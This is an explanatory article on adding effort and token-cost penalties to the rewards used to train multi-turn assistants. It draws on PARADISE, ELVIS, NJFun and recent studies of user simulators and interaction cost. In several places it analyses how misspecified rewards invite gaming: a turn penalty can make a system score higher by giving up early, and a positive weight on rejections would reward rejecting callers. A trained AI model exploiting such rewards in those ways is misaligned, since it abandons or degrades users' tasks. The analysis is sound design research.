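# Penalizing User Effort and Token Cost in the Rewards of Multi-Turn Assistants

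## Why charge an assistant for the effort a conversation takes?

A conversational assistant is a language model that works on a user's task over several turns, each consisting of a user message and the assistant's reply. Developers often train such assistants with a reward, a number that scores each practice conversation. The simplest reward reflects only whether the user got what they wanted, such as working code, a correct answer, or a usable document. Some training methods also subtract an efficiency term, a penalty that may increase with the number of turns, the amount of text the user had to read and type, or the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes) the assistant produced.

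Two conversations in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) show why one might charge an assistant for the user's effort. Both start from the same writing request. In the first, the assistant immediately writes a long draft that misses what the user had in mind, and the user has to explain the problem twice and read two more long drafts. In the second, the assistant starts with a question about the tone, which the user answers. It then writes a draft that the user never sees, predicts a complaint about one weak section, and revises the draft. The user reads only the revised version and accepts it.

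If a grader gives the final documents from two conversations the same mark, a reward for success alone is also the same for both, so training favours neither.

The gap can be far wider than this. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) analysed sessions in which real people planned trips with an AI agent. Among completed sessions in the top quality band, interaction cost, a weighted count of the user's and agent's tokens, ranged from 854 to 60,324, a factor of about 70. A success score doesn't measure this difference, though some of it presumably comes from the people and the trips rather than from the agent.

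### How training on whole conversations works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and writes by sampling from those probabilities one token at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, writes the simplest form of this policy as $\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of reply $r_t$ at turn $t$ given the history $h_t$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. During training, conversations are sampled and scored, and $\theta$ is adjusted to make the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely.

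In a conversation, each reply changes what the user writes next. A clarifying question, which asks for information only the user has, may bring out a constraint the user forgot to mention. A premature draft brings a complaint. Li and colleagues point out that a test on fixed transcripts, however long, lacks this property because the next message stays the same whatever the model writes.

The case for a conversation-level reward, a single score for the whole exchange, is that the value of some replies only appears later. The *CollabLLM* paper (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training method that penalizes the tokens users read and write, gives the example of a user who wants an engaging article. An assistant rewarded reply by reply may write a decent introduction and then a decent list of conclusions that doesn't fit with it. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the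 introduction's tone would help with this, but a reply-by-reply score may well rate the question poorly because it adds no text to the article.

Training of this kind needs many conversations. The mathematics run of Zeng and colleagues went through 3,263 tasks twice, with four conversations per task each time, or about 26,000 in total. A second language model, called a user simulator, therefore takes the person's place. It receives the user's goal, which the assistant does not see, and writes the user's messages. The choice of simulator affects how well the trained assistant does with real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants that differed only in the simulator and ran a study with 283 people. Against the untrained assistant, the one trained with a simulator that had only role-play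 instructions won 51% of comparisons, which is close to chance. The one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%.

Both Zeng and colleagues and Suh and colleagues train their assistants with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each task, GRPO runs the assistant and the simulator through several complete conversations, which differ because the model draws its tokens at random. It scores each conversation, compares the score with the group's average, and makes the assistant's tokens from above-average conversations more likely and those from below-average ones less likely. Training changes only the assistant. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on learned user simulators, the simulator stays fixed, and the user's messages remain in the history that the assistant conditions on but are excluded from the training objective.

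With a success-only reward, if all four conversations in a group succeed, each score equals the group average and the task provides no training signal. Graded scores, such as the share of unit tests passed, produce fewer exact ties, but a long conversation still counts the same as a short one with an equal score.

*UserProxyBench* (2026), a benchmark for user simulators, has a measured case of this blindness. Some simulated users gave away more than their instructions allowed. In successful conversations with them, the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions, for exactly the same reward. The behaviour that training would reinforce had changed and the score had not. (The benchmark used a fixed agent, so how far a trained one would drift is an open question.)

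### Success minus a price

Adding an efficiency term gives the general objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim (\pi_\theta,\, U)}\big[\, R_{\text{task}}(\tau, z) \;-\; \lambda\, C(\tau) \,\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is one complete conversation, produced by the assistant's policy $\pi_\theta$ and the user $U$ (a person or a simulator), and $z$ is what the user wants, which the assistant cannot see. $R_{\text{task}}(\tau, z)$ is the task reward, the score for getting the job done. $C(\tau)$ is the total interaction cost of the conversation, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ converts that cost into units of task reward. The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over tasks and the randomness in conversations, and $\max_\theta$ means that training adjusts the policy's parameters to make this average as large as possible. PARADISE, a 1997 framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, already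 weighed task success against the cost of the conversation.

$\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between $C$ and the task reward. Suppose $C$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the conversation used its whole allowance, and the task reward is the share of unit tests the code passes. With $\lambda = 0.1$, using the whole allowance lowers the reward as much as failing one test in ten. With $\lambda = 2$, using half the allowance cancels the reward for perfect code, and the assistant does best by saying very little.

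Suppose four conversations all succeed, with costs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Without a penalty, they earn the same reward. At $\lambda = 0.1$ their rewards are 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92, with an average of 0.95, so GRPO reinforces the two lower-cost ones. A conversation that failed quickly, at a cost of 0.1, would score −0.01, far below all of them. A small penalty therefore mostly serves to rank successful conversations by cost, while still keeping them above failed ones.

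### Who bears which cost

Developers can put different quantities into $C$, and the bills go to different people.

The burden of extra turns falls mainly on the user, who has to read, decide what is wrong, write again and wait. The number of turns is a coarse measure of the user's time, since a one-word confirmation and a page of corrections both count as one turn. The amount of text the user reads and types is a finer measure.

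Each token the assistant generates costs the provider money for computing and takes some of the user's time. The user waits while the model generates the token and, if it is visible, also spends time reading it. Hidden tokens, such as private reasoning or discarded drafts, add to the computing and waiting but not to the reading.

In the opening pair, the conversation that spared its user two corrections contained at least one draft that never appeared on the screen. Zeng and colleagues leave hidden drafts out of the interaction cost because the user never reads them. That is reasonable if the aim is to save the user reading and typing, but the provider still pays to generate the drafts, and a user in a hurry might mind the wait.

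### Least collaborative effort

Psychologists were asking whose effort speakers try to save long before anyone trained an assistant. Older theories held that a speaker uses the shortest phrase that lets the listener pick out the right object. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) tested a different view. Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards, which showed abstract figures built from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, talked the other through putting the cards in a given order. Each of eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time.

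Directors needed an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, but only 8 words and about one turn by the sixth. One director first described a figure as looking like a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and from the fourth round on called it "the ice skater".

Speakers also offered phrases they knew to be inadequate, or let their voice rise to invite help, which makes little sense if each utterance should be as short as possible and still sufficient. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain this with the principle of least collaborative effort, under which partners try to minimize their combined work from the start of a reference until both accept it. A more careful first phrase usually needs less correction. But a speaker who is short of time, or who doesn't know what the listener will recognize, may do better to try a phrase and let the listener fix it.

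Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide this effort into eleven costs, of which three matter most here. Formulation costs are the speaker's effort in planning and wording an utterance. Reception costs are the addressee's effort in listening or reading, including waiting while the speaker produces a turn. Repair costs are both parties' effort in correcting a misunderstanding. In the opening pair, the first user reads three replies and makes two repairs, wording a new message each time. The second user reads one question, answers it, and reads one draft.

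Reducing one kind of effort can also increase another, and the medium affects how much. Handing over to the other speaker takes little effort face to face but a lot on a keyboard, so people who type try to do more within each turn. A low turn count therefore doesn't prove that a conversation took little effort.

Imai and colleagues apply the framework to AI and warn that an agent can look helpful while shifting much of the work of reaching an understanding onto the user. The framework transfers imperfectly, partly because the principle describes what people do, which doesn't settle whether a designer should reward the same thing. The 1986 evidence for it also comes from only eight pairs of students sorting cards. Another difference is that when two people talk, both feel the effort they save. An assistant's effort is a computing bill, which shares no natural unit with a user's annoyance at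 typing a third correction, so whoever defines $C$ has to choose the conversion rate.

### A count does not separate waste from work

The card sorters used five times as many words in the first round as in the last, but in that first round they established the short names that made later rounds quick. An efficiency term computed on the first round alone would have penalized this useful talk.

Imai and colleagues find the same ambiguity between tasks. When people worked with an agent to write a related-work section (the part of a research paper that surveys earlier studies), the correlation between the quality of the text and the cost of the session was +0.55. It was +0.27 for travel planning, −0.13 for analyzing data tables, and −0.48 for making a data visualization. A uniform penalty on length would therefore tend to penalize the better related-work sections. The figures for related-work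 sections and data visualization each come from fewer than fifty sessions, and they don't establish causation, since a user may well talk longer because the chart is going badly.

The same study compares its most and least productive sessions, defining productivity as quality minus cost, with both put on a common scale. Agents asked 1.81 probing questions per session in both groups, but users had to make 0.83 repairs per session in the unproductive group and 0.22 in the productive one. Early questions may prevent later repairs, but this comparison doesn't establish that. The productive sessions are shorter partly because cost lowers the productivity score, and shorter sessions leave less room for repairs.

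The objective handles some of this. In the opening pair, $C$ penalizes the exchange about tone as much as a correction of the same length. Over many sampled conversations, the task reward can still separate useful questions from idle ones, because the useful ones lead to better results. This only works for value that the task reward measures. Imai and colleagues mention the student who gets the correct answer immediately, in the shortest conversation possible, and learns nothing. If the task reward checks only the answer, the explanation the student needed adds to $C$ and contributes nothing to $R_{\text{task}}$, so training will remove it along with the padding.

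## How did earlier dialogue systems weigh success against the cost of talking?

Telephone dialogue systems of the 1990s often misheard callers, so designers had to decide how much of a caller's time to spend on checking. In 1995, Danieli and Gerbino compared two Italian train-timetable systems that checked in different ways. Agent A asked callers to answer yes or no to confirm what it had heard. Agent B included what it had heard in its next question, such as when the caller wanted to leave Merano for Milan, and relied on the caller to object if it was wrong. Agent A completed more calls successfully, but its conversations were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino had no way to tell whether the difference in success or the difference in length mattered more.

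*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed using users' own ratings to estimate how strongly success and various costs are related to satisfaction, then using those estimates as weights.

### How PARADISE computes a score

The evaluator first lists the information that the caller and the system must exchange. For the timetable, this is the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the train's departure time. After each conversation, the evaluator compares the values exchanged with the correct ones. The kappa statistic turns these comparisons into a measure of success:

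$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

$P(A)$ is the share of values that match, and $P(E)$ is the share expected to match by chance. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when everything matches. Correcting for chance makes tasks more comparable, since a system that guesses between two options is right more often than one that guesses among fifty. Consider an invented data set modelled loosely on the Italian results, with 7.9% of values expected to match by chance. Agent A matches 79.5% of values and Agent B matches 59%, which gives kappas of 0.777 and 0.555.

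A cost can be any measure of the conversation that should be kept low, such as the number of turns, elapsed time, or the number of repair utterances. In the paper's sample conversations, the one with Agent A takes 23 utterances, ten of them repairs. The one with Agent B takes ten utterances, including one repair that counts as half because the caller also uses it to say when she wants to travel.

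Seconds, utterances and kappa are on different scales, so each measure $x$ becomes a z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations: $\mathcal{N}(x) = (x - \bar{x})/\sigma_x$. The score of a conversation is then

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

where $c_i$ are the costs, and $\alpha$ and $w_i$ are the weights. To find the weights, the evaluator asks users to rate their satisfaction and runs a linear regression, which picks the weights that best predict the ratings from success and costs. After that, the formula can score new conversations without a survey.

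The regression on ratings from sixteen invented users gives a weight of 0.40 to kappa and 0.78 to repair utterances. The total number of utterances drops out of the regression, partly because its 0.91 correlation with the number of repairs means it adds little information.

Walker and colleagues apply these weights to the part of a call in which the system corrects a misheard departure city. Agent A's method is more accurate but slow. Its kappa is 0.71 standard deviations above average and its number of repair utterances is 0.72 above, so its score is 0.40 × 0.71 − 0.78 × 0.72 = −0.28. Agent B's method is less accurate, with a kappa 0.71 standard deviations below average, but it needs far fewer repair utterances, at 0.94 below. Its score is 0.45, so Agent B's method is better by this formula.

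One can also convert the weights back into ordinary units. Across the sixteen invented conversations, the standard deviation is about 0.35 for kappa and about 12.3 for the number of repair utterances. Raising kappa from 0.46 to 1 therefore improves the score about as much as avoiding ten repair utterances. This equivalence depends on the spread of the data as well as on the weights. If another system's repair counts varied half as much, each repair would lower the score twice as much under the same weights.

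Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the success measure, kappa, gives all correct answers equal credit. A system that takes an extra turn to mention an express train gets no higher kappa for it, although the turn may have made the conversation longer.

### Dialogue as a Markov decision process

PARADISE scores finished conversations, but a system has to choose what to do during one. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert connected scoring with choosing actions in *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000). They treated dialogue design as an optimization problem and described a dialogue system by its states, the actions available in each state, and a strategy for choosing among them. A state might record that the system has heard a town name with low confidence. Assuming that the probabilities of the next state and the cost of an action depend only on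 the current state and the action, the system is a Markov decision process, and standard algorithms can find the best strategy.

The objective is a weighted sum of several dimensions of the dialogue. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list dialogue duration, internal processing cost, database access cost, and user satisfaction. The sum therefore combines the machine's costs with the user's, and the designer chooses the weights.

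The algorithms work backwards from the end of the conversation. They compute the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

$R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, which is negative if the action carries a penalty. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ comes next. The last part is the value of acting as well as possible from $s'$ onward, so a question gets credit for its later benefits.

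Levin and colleagues tried weighing success against the cost of talking in a travel-planning system with a simulated user. The system learned to wait to search the database until it had collected many of the traveller's constraints.

### ELVIS: a reward fitted to callers' ratings

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2011; first published in 2000) used a PARADISE score as the reward for learning. Its system, ELVIS, read people their email over the telephone. In training, 73 people made three calls each while ELVIS chose at random among several strategies. One choice was who should lead the conversation. With system initiative, ELVIS asked for one item at a time, while with mixed initiative it waited for a request such as "Read me my messages from Kim" and stepped in only if the caller got stuck.

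The regression on the callers' ratings gave this reward, with each measure standardized:

$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn\%} + 0.15\,\text{Rejection\%}$$

Comp is whether callers said they had completed the task, and MRS is a score for how well ELVIS recognized their speech. The other two terms are the rates at which callers interrupted ELVIS and at which ELVIS replied that it hadn't understood. The four terms together explain 39% of the variance in satisfaction. Elapsed time and the number of turns were also candidates, but neither contributed significantly, so the reward did not directly penalize length.

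The positive weight on rejections is odd, since callers presumably dislike being told they weren't understood. It may come from the overlap with the recognition score, which also takes rejections into account. The weight may do little harm when predicting ratings, but in a reward it would encourage a system to reject more of what callers say. ELVIS could hardly learn to do this because its responses to poorly recognized speech were fixed.

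The learning algorithm chose system initiative, and six new callers tried the resulting system in 18 calls. These are the averages per call:

| | Training, system initiative | Training, mixed initiative | Test, learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers reporting completion | 87% | 80% | 94% |
| User turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| Elapsed time (seconds) | 339 | 296 | 369 |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
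| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 28.9 | 25.0 | 31.7 |

Average satisfaction rose from 27.5 over all the training calls to 31.7 in the test (p = .047), although calls became about a minute longer. I would not rely on the size of that gain.

The test had just six callers. Of the four quantities in the fitted reward, only completion clearly improved. Recognition was about the same as in training, and callers interrupted ELVIS 7.8 times per call, up from 3.7. The reward therefore explains little of the rise, and the test callers may have been easier to please.

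### NJFun: a reward for success alone

*Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) used a simpler reward. Its system, NJFun, suggested things to do in New Jersey and had to find out what activity, place and time of day the caller wanted. The reward was +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the three values in the caller's assigned task and −1 otherwise, with no penalty for turns.

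NJFun's strategy determined how open its questions were and whether it confirmed what it had recognized. It had two options in each of 42 states, so there were $2^{42}$ possible strategies. The researchers collected 311 training calls from 54 AT&T employees, with NJFun's options selected at random, and used the calls to estimate the transition probabilities. They then tested the learned strategy on 21 other employees, who made 124 calls.

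The learned strategy opened with "How may I help you?", asked narrower questions when that failed, and confirmed mainly when recognition confidence was low. It often skipped confirmation when confidence was high, even though the reward did not penalize extra turns. Confirming was presumably risky because the system could mishear the answer, though some of the learned choices may also reflect noise in a small data set.

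Task completion with NJFun rose from 52% to 64% (p = .059), but callers' ratings didn't change significantly, which is a problem for anyone who uses task success as a proxy for satisfaction. For example, callers' agreement that they would use the system regularly went from 2.87 to 2.72 on a five-point scale.

### One point per turn, twenty for success

Later work on statistical dialogue systems often used a fixed reward of −1 for each turn and +20 for a successful conversation. If $p$ is the probability of success and $T$ the number of turns, the expected reward is

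$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 20p - \mathbb{E}[T]$$

An action that adds one turn and raises the probability of success by $\Delta p$ changes the expected reward by $20\,\Delta p - 1$. The extra turn is worth taking if $\Delta p$ exceeds five percentage points. In the notation of the general objective, with success worth 1 and cost counted in turns, the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 0.05.

Suppose a system gets 20 points for success and loses 1 for each extra turn. It has heard "Lambertville" and is right with probability $q$. If it goes ahead without checking, a mistake means failure, so its expected reward from success is $20q$. If it asks for confirmation, it takes one extra turn, plus another to ask again if it was wrong, and then always succeeds, for an expected reward of $20 - 1 - (1 - q) = 18 + q$. Confirming is better whenever $q$ is below 18/19, or about 95%.

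Under the same reward, a success after 25 turns earns −5, while giving up after one turn earns −1. A system that predicts a task will take 25 turns therefore earns a higher reward by giving up after the first.

ELVIS's training calls give a rough test of the convention. System initiative took 4.5 more user turns than mixed initiative, so at five points per turn it would have to raise completion by more than 22.5 percentage points to come out ahead. It raised completion by seven. Each call contained two tasks, but even halving the extra turns leaves a required gain of about eleven points. Under the convention, mixed initiative would therefore score higher, although callers rated it almost four points lower. They probably did so because ELVIS recognized their speech much less accurately in those calls, and a turn count doesn't measure how annoying it is to be misheard.

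### Fitted weights or hand-set weights?

Designers who fit weights to ratings assume that a satisfaction survey measures what they care about, and that success and costs add up without interacting. They also assume that a relationship found in past conversations will still hold once they train a system to exploit it. ELVIS's positive weight on rejections is a reason to doubt this last assumption.

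Designers who set weights by hand need no ratings, and anyone can see the trade-off they chose, but they still have to justify it. The figure of five percentage points follows from the choice of 20 and 1, which doesn't show that users would accept that trade-off. The figure is also the same for hurried and patient callers. Pietquin and Renals noted in 2002 that the quality of a learned strategy depends on how designers define the criterion it optimizes, as well as on how accurate the model of the environment is.

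There is less evidence on whether fitted weights transfer to other systems. Walker and colleagues warned against applying a fitted formula to other agents or tasks before repeated studies had shown which factors generalize. ELVIS's formula predicted held-out calls about as well as the calls used to fit it, explaining 38% of the variance, but all the calls came from the same system and the same pool of callers. Walker mentions "some evidence" that the formula may generalize to other systems, but also expects that users' preferences could change as they gain experience. Neither the original PARADISE paper, which used invented data, nor the ELVIS experiment fitted weights on one system and tested them on another, so poor transfer remains a risk that neither has demonstrated.

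NJFun's results suggest a related problem. Its reward was set by hand, but the learned strategy's improvement for expert use did not carry over to novice use. Singh and colleagues counted each person's first two tasks as novice use and the remaining four as expert use. For expert use, completion rose from 46% with the random strategies to 69% with the learned one. For novice use it fell from 66% to 55%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so differences between the tasks could explain part of the gap. But two-thirds of the training tasks counted as expert use, and a strategy that maximizes the average can perform worse for the smaller group.

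PARADISE has since fallen out of favour. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of evaluation methods, describes sophisticated chatbots as too complex for PARADISE to assess effectively. The productivity score of Imai and colleagues keeps PARADISE's basic form, but gives quality and cost equal weight by default instead of fitting the weights to users' ratings.

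## How can the burden of reading and typing be measured?

PARADISE and the telephone systems that followed it used measures such as turns, seconds and repairs. A person who types to a language model also has to read replies that may run to several pages, word each request, and work out whether the answer is right. To penalize that effort in training, a developer needs a quantity that software can compute from each practice conversation, but every available quantity leaves out part of the effort.

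### What each measure misses

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a weekend itinerary, receives a two-page plan, and replies "change the hotel".

| Measure | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | The number of exchanges | The two pages of reading |
| User tokens | The text the user sent | Deleted text and the time spent deciding what to ask |
| Visible assistant tokens | The text on the screen | Whether the user read it or skipped it |
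| Elapsed time | Everything from the first message to the last | What the time went on, including coffee breaks |
| Keystrokes | Typing, including deletions | Reading, thinking and dictation |
| Rated workload | How demanding the user found the task | Effort the user doesn't notice or remember |
| A language model's estimate | The content of a request, such as whether the user must look something up | The effort a real person actually made |

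These measures can give different results even for one short message. In *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020), 28 people saw sets of three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and composed a short sentence about each set on a phone by typing or dictating. Dictating took 20.8 seconds per sentence, 29% less than the 29.2 seconds for typing. Participants also filled in NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Typing and dictating differed significantly only in physical demand, and 14 people preferred typing while 12 preferred dictating. A sample of 28 could miss a modest difference in workload, but the time saved didn't make dictation feel much easier overall.

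When typing, participants also fixed errors amounting to about 15% of the characters they entered, and the finished sentences showed little trace of these corrections. Counting keystrokes captures the deletions that counting user tokens misses. However, autocorrect distorts a keystroke count downward, since one tap can insert several characters.

Elapsed time includes deletions and thinking, but it can only be measured with real people. A user simulator's writing time depends on the hardware, so in simulated training the human time has to be predicted from the text. Asking people how long something felt isn't a safe substitute for timing them. Imai and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI but believed they had been 20% faster.

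A language model can estimate effort from content that the counts ignore. "What is your passport number?" is short, but answering it may mean searching through a drawer. PPP, a method for training agents that ask questions, sorts the questions into classes by how much effort they take to answer. Such estimates are still predictions about people, so developers would need to compare them with real people's times or ratings before relying on them.

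### A price per word from human speeds

Time gives reading and typing a common unit. If one knows how fast people usually do each, a transcript can be converted into minutes.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. Textbooks often give 300, a figure Brysbaert traces partly to tests with short, easy passages and to a widely reproduced table of ten skilled readers who seem to have been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

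Karat, Halverson and colleagues (1999) measured typing speed in *Patterns of entry and correction in large vocabulary continuous speech recognition systems*. People typed 32.5 words per minute when copying excerpts from novels and 19 when composing replies to prompts.

At these speeds a word takes 0.25 seconds to read and 3.16 seconds to compose, so a typed word costs about 12.5 times as much time as a read one. If the user types $u$ words and reads $a$ words, the conversation takes

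$$T = \frac{u}{19} + \frac{a}{238} \ \text{minutes}$$

Multiplying by 19 expresses the same cost in typed words:

$$C_{\text{time}} = u + 0.08\,a$$

The weight of 0.08 also applies to tokens if the user's text and the assistant's text have about the same number of tokens per word.

Composing a word took 1.3 seconds longer than copying one. If people spend that extra time deciding what to write, it makes up about two-fifths of the time spent composing a word, and a faster keyboard won't remove it.

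### Typing and dictation since 1999

People may well type faster now than they did in 1999. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* reports on an online typing test taken by 168,000 volunteers. Most computer users type around 30 to 60 words per minute and some exceed 120, according to Aalto University's news article about the study, *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*. For phones, *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* reports an average of 36.2 words per minute among 37,370 volunteers. Those volunteers were copying text, so the figure leaves out the work of deciding what to write.

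The experiment by Foley and colleagues does include that work. Once participants started entering text, they composed at 35 words per minute by typing and 117 by dictating. But they spent 11.0 seconds preparing to dictate and only 5.3 preparing to type, presumably because a speaker has to plan more of the sentence in advance. The average sentence had 58 characters, or 11.6 words at five characters per word, the usual convention in text-entry studies. Dividing this length by the total time gives about 24 words per minute for typing and 33 for dictating.

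| How the user enters text | Words per minute | Cost of one entered word, in words read |
|---|---|---|
| Composing on a computer, 1999 | 19 | 12.5 |
| Composing on a phone, with preparation | 24 | 10 |
| Dictating to a phone, with preparation | 33 | 7 |
| Composing on a phone, without preparation | 35 | 7 |
| Dictating to a phone, without preparation | 117 | 2 |

The last column assumes a reading speed of 238 words per minute. An ordinary English word is about six characters long, including the space, so measuring reading in five-character words as well would raise the four phone values by roughly a fifth.

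*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) reports higher speeds, with professionals composing at 40 to 80 words per minute on a keyboard and AI-assisted dictation reaching 130 to 154. At these speeds, typing a word would take as long as reading three to six words, and dictating one would take as long as reading fewer than two. The figures are second-hand and come partly from Nuance, which sells dictation software, so they deserve less weight than the experiments.

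Dictation can also create work for the user later in the conversation. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) found that spoken-style input harmed models' answers more than typing errors did. The largest harm came from the layer in dictation software that rewrites what the user said. A user who saves ten seconds by dictating may therefore spend longer correcting the result. The experiment used a language model to simulate speech instead of recording people. Letting the answering model reason first removed most of the harm, so the problem may be small with strong assistants.

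### People don't read every token alike

The reading rate is an average too. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute, and older people and those reading English as a second language read more slowly. Speed also depends on the reader's purpose. Brysbaert reports the psychologist Ronald Carver's estimates of 138 words per minute for memorizing a text, 200 for learning from it, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning it for a particular word. If a user composes at 19 words per minute, typing one word takes as long as reading about seven words to memorize them or scanning about 34.

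Eye tracking gives some idea of how people read replies from language models. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded gaze and mouse movements while people looked at one reply or at two side by side. On average, they paid more attention to the early part of a reply than to the rest. They reached the end of short replies quickly and then reread them. They moved through longer replies more slowly and spent more time near the beginning.

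This suggests that readers usually give more attention to the hundredth token of a reply than to the thousandth, whereas a fixed penalty per token is the same for both. However, the participants were reading replies in a study, and someone looking for a bug fix might go straight to the code at the end.

The *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 readers and found that longer words took more reading. A token count partly captures this because long words often consist of several tokens. The replies that readers preferred also had more words than the ones they rejected, so a longer reply can be worth the extra reading.

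### How Imai and colleagues combine quality and cost

Imai and colleagues applied a penalty for reading and typing to 226 sessions with real users. Of these, 184 were completed sessions from Collaborative Gym (CoGym), a platform where a person and an agent share a workspace and the agent can search, edit documents and run code. The CoGym agents used GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table and writing a related-work section. In the other 42 sessions, university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large set of ChatGPT conversations and chart the result.

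A language model graded each final product from 1 to 5 with a rubric for the task. Two of the researchers graded a subset themselves. Their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the model's on the CoGym tasks and 0.74 on the visualizations, compared with 0.81 between the two people. The interaction cost was

$$C = \text{user tokens} + 0.5 \times \text{agent tokens}$$

and the productivity of session $i$ was

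$$P_z(i) = z(Q_i) - z(C_i)$$

where $Q_i$ is the quality score and $z$ is the z-score among sessions on the same task. A plan one standard deviation better than average, from a session half a standard deviation costlier than average, scores 0.5.

This formula produces the 70.6-fold range of costs among the best travel plans, but that range may exaggerate the differences in effort. The highest cost among those sessions was 60,324. Using the average speeds above and the common rule of thumb of three-quarters of a word per token, reading and typing that much would take at least six hours. The user more likely skipped much of it or pasted text in. Imai and colleagues note that the CoGym agents sometimes produced long outputs from their tools.

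Wide differences in cost also remained when the researchers grouped sessions by users' own ratings instead of the rubric scores, so these differences don't depend on the model's grading.

### Which ratings fell as cost rose

If users mind extra effort, they should give lower ratings to sessions that require more of it but are of the same quality. Imai and colleagues tested this with partial correlations, which measure how effort and ratings vary together when quality is held constant.

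| Rating | Sessions | Correlation with cost at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (CoGym) | 184 | −0.24 |
| Communication (CoGym) | 41 | −0.14 |
| Outcome quality (CoGym) | 155 | −0.04 |
| Speed (visualization) | 42 | −0.07 |
| Effectiveness (visualization) | 42 | +0.13 |
| Confidence (visualization) | 42 | +0.41 |

Only satisfaction fell significantly as the burden of reading and typing rose. Confidence in the result rose significantly, perhaps because people treated their effort as an investment, as Imai and colleagues suggest. Alternatively, some students may have used the extra messages to check their analysis, which would have given them good reason to be more confident.

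The other four correlations were not significant, but the samples are too small to conclude that users ignored cost. With 41 sessions, for example, the correlation of −0.14 for communication is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to +0.2.

The ratings also had little relation to the rubric scores. Users' ratings of outcome quality correlated at +0.14 with the rubric's measure of quality, and the correlations for the other five ratings were between −0.09 and +0.03. Users may have cared about things the rubric omits, or may have missed faults that the grader noticed. Either way, a session can have a high productivity score even if its user didn't think the result was good.

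### Who asked and who repaired

Imai and colleagues compared the 59 most productive sessions with the 59 least productive. Agents asked the same average number of probing questions in both groups, but the productive sessions had roughly half as many turns. Questions appeared in 44% of the agents' turns in productive sessions and 27% in unproductive ones (an appendix gives 51% and 25%), mostly because the productive sessions were shorter.

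The timing of the questions is similarly hard to interpret. In the first 30% of a session, agents asked questions in 48% of their turns in the productive group and 31% in the other group. But the first 30% of a short session may be only a turn or two, when any sensible agent would ask what the user wants.

The figures for users are harder to explain by length. Users made 0.080 repairs per turn in unproductive sessions and 0.039 in productive ones, so the longer sessions had more repairs even in proportion to their turns. Users also asked more probing questions in unproductive sessions, at 0.43 per turn compared with 0.27. The difference in their clarifications, 0.067 per turn compared with 0.054, was not significant.

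Imai and colleagues conclude that in productive sessions the agent takes on more of the work of reaching an understanding. Their data are consistent with that but observational. A user with a vague or difficult request may need more repairs and also write more, whatever the agent asks. The correlation between agents' questions and productivity also varied by task, from +0.35 for related-work sections and +0.24 for travel to close to zero for tables and visualizations. An experiment that made some agents ask early and others wait could separate these explanations, and Imai and colleagues call for one.

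### Two to one or twelve to one?

The cost formula gives agent tokens, which the user reads, a weight of 0.5, so one typed token counts as much as two read tokens. Imai and colleagues justify the lower weight by saying that reading is typically faster than composing, citing Brysbaert and Karat. But the speeds in those two sources imply a weight of about 0.08, so the formula weights reading about six times as heavily as time alone would justify.

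A weighted word count can rank two sessions in the opposite order from the time they take. Suppose one user types 200 words and reads 4,000, and another types 600 and reads 2,000. If each word read counts half as much as a word typed, the first session scores 2,200 and the second 1,600. At average speeds, however, the first user spends about 27 minutes reading and typing, and the second about 40.

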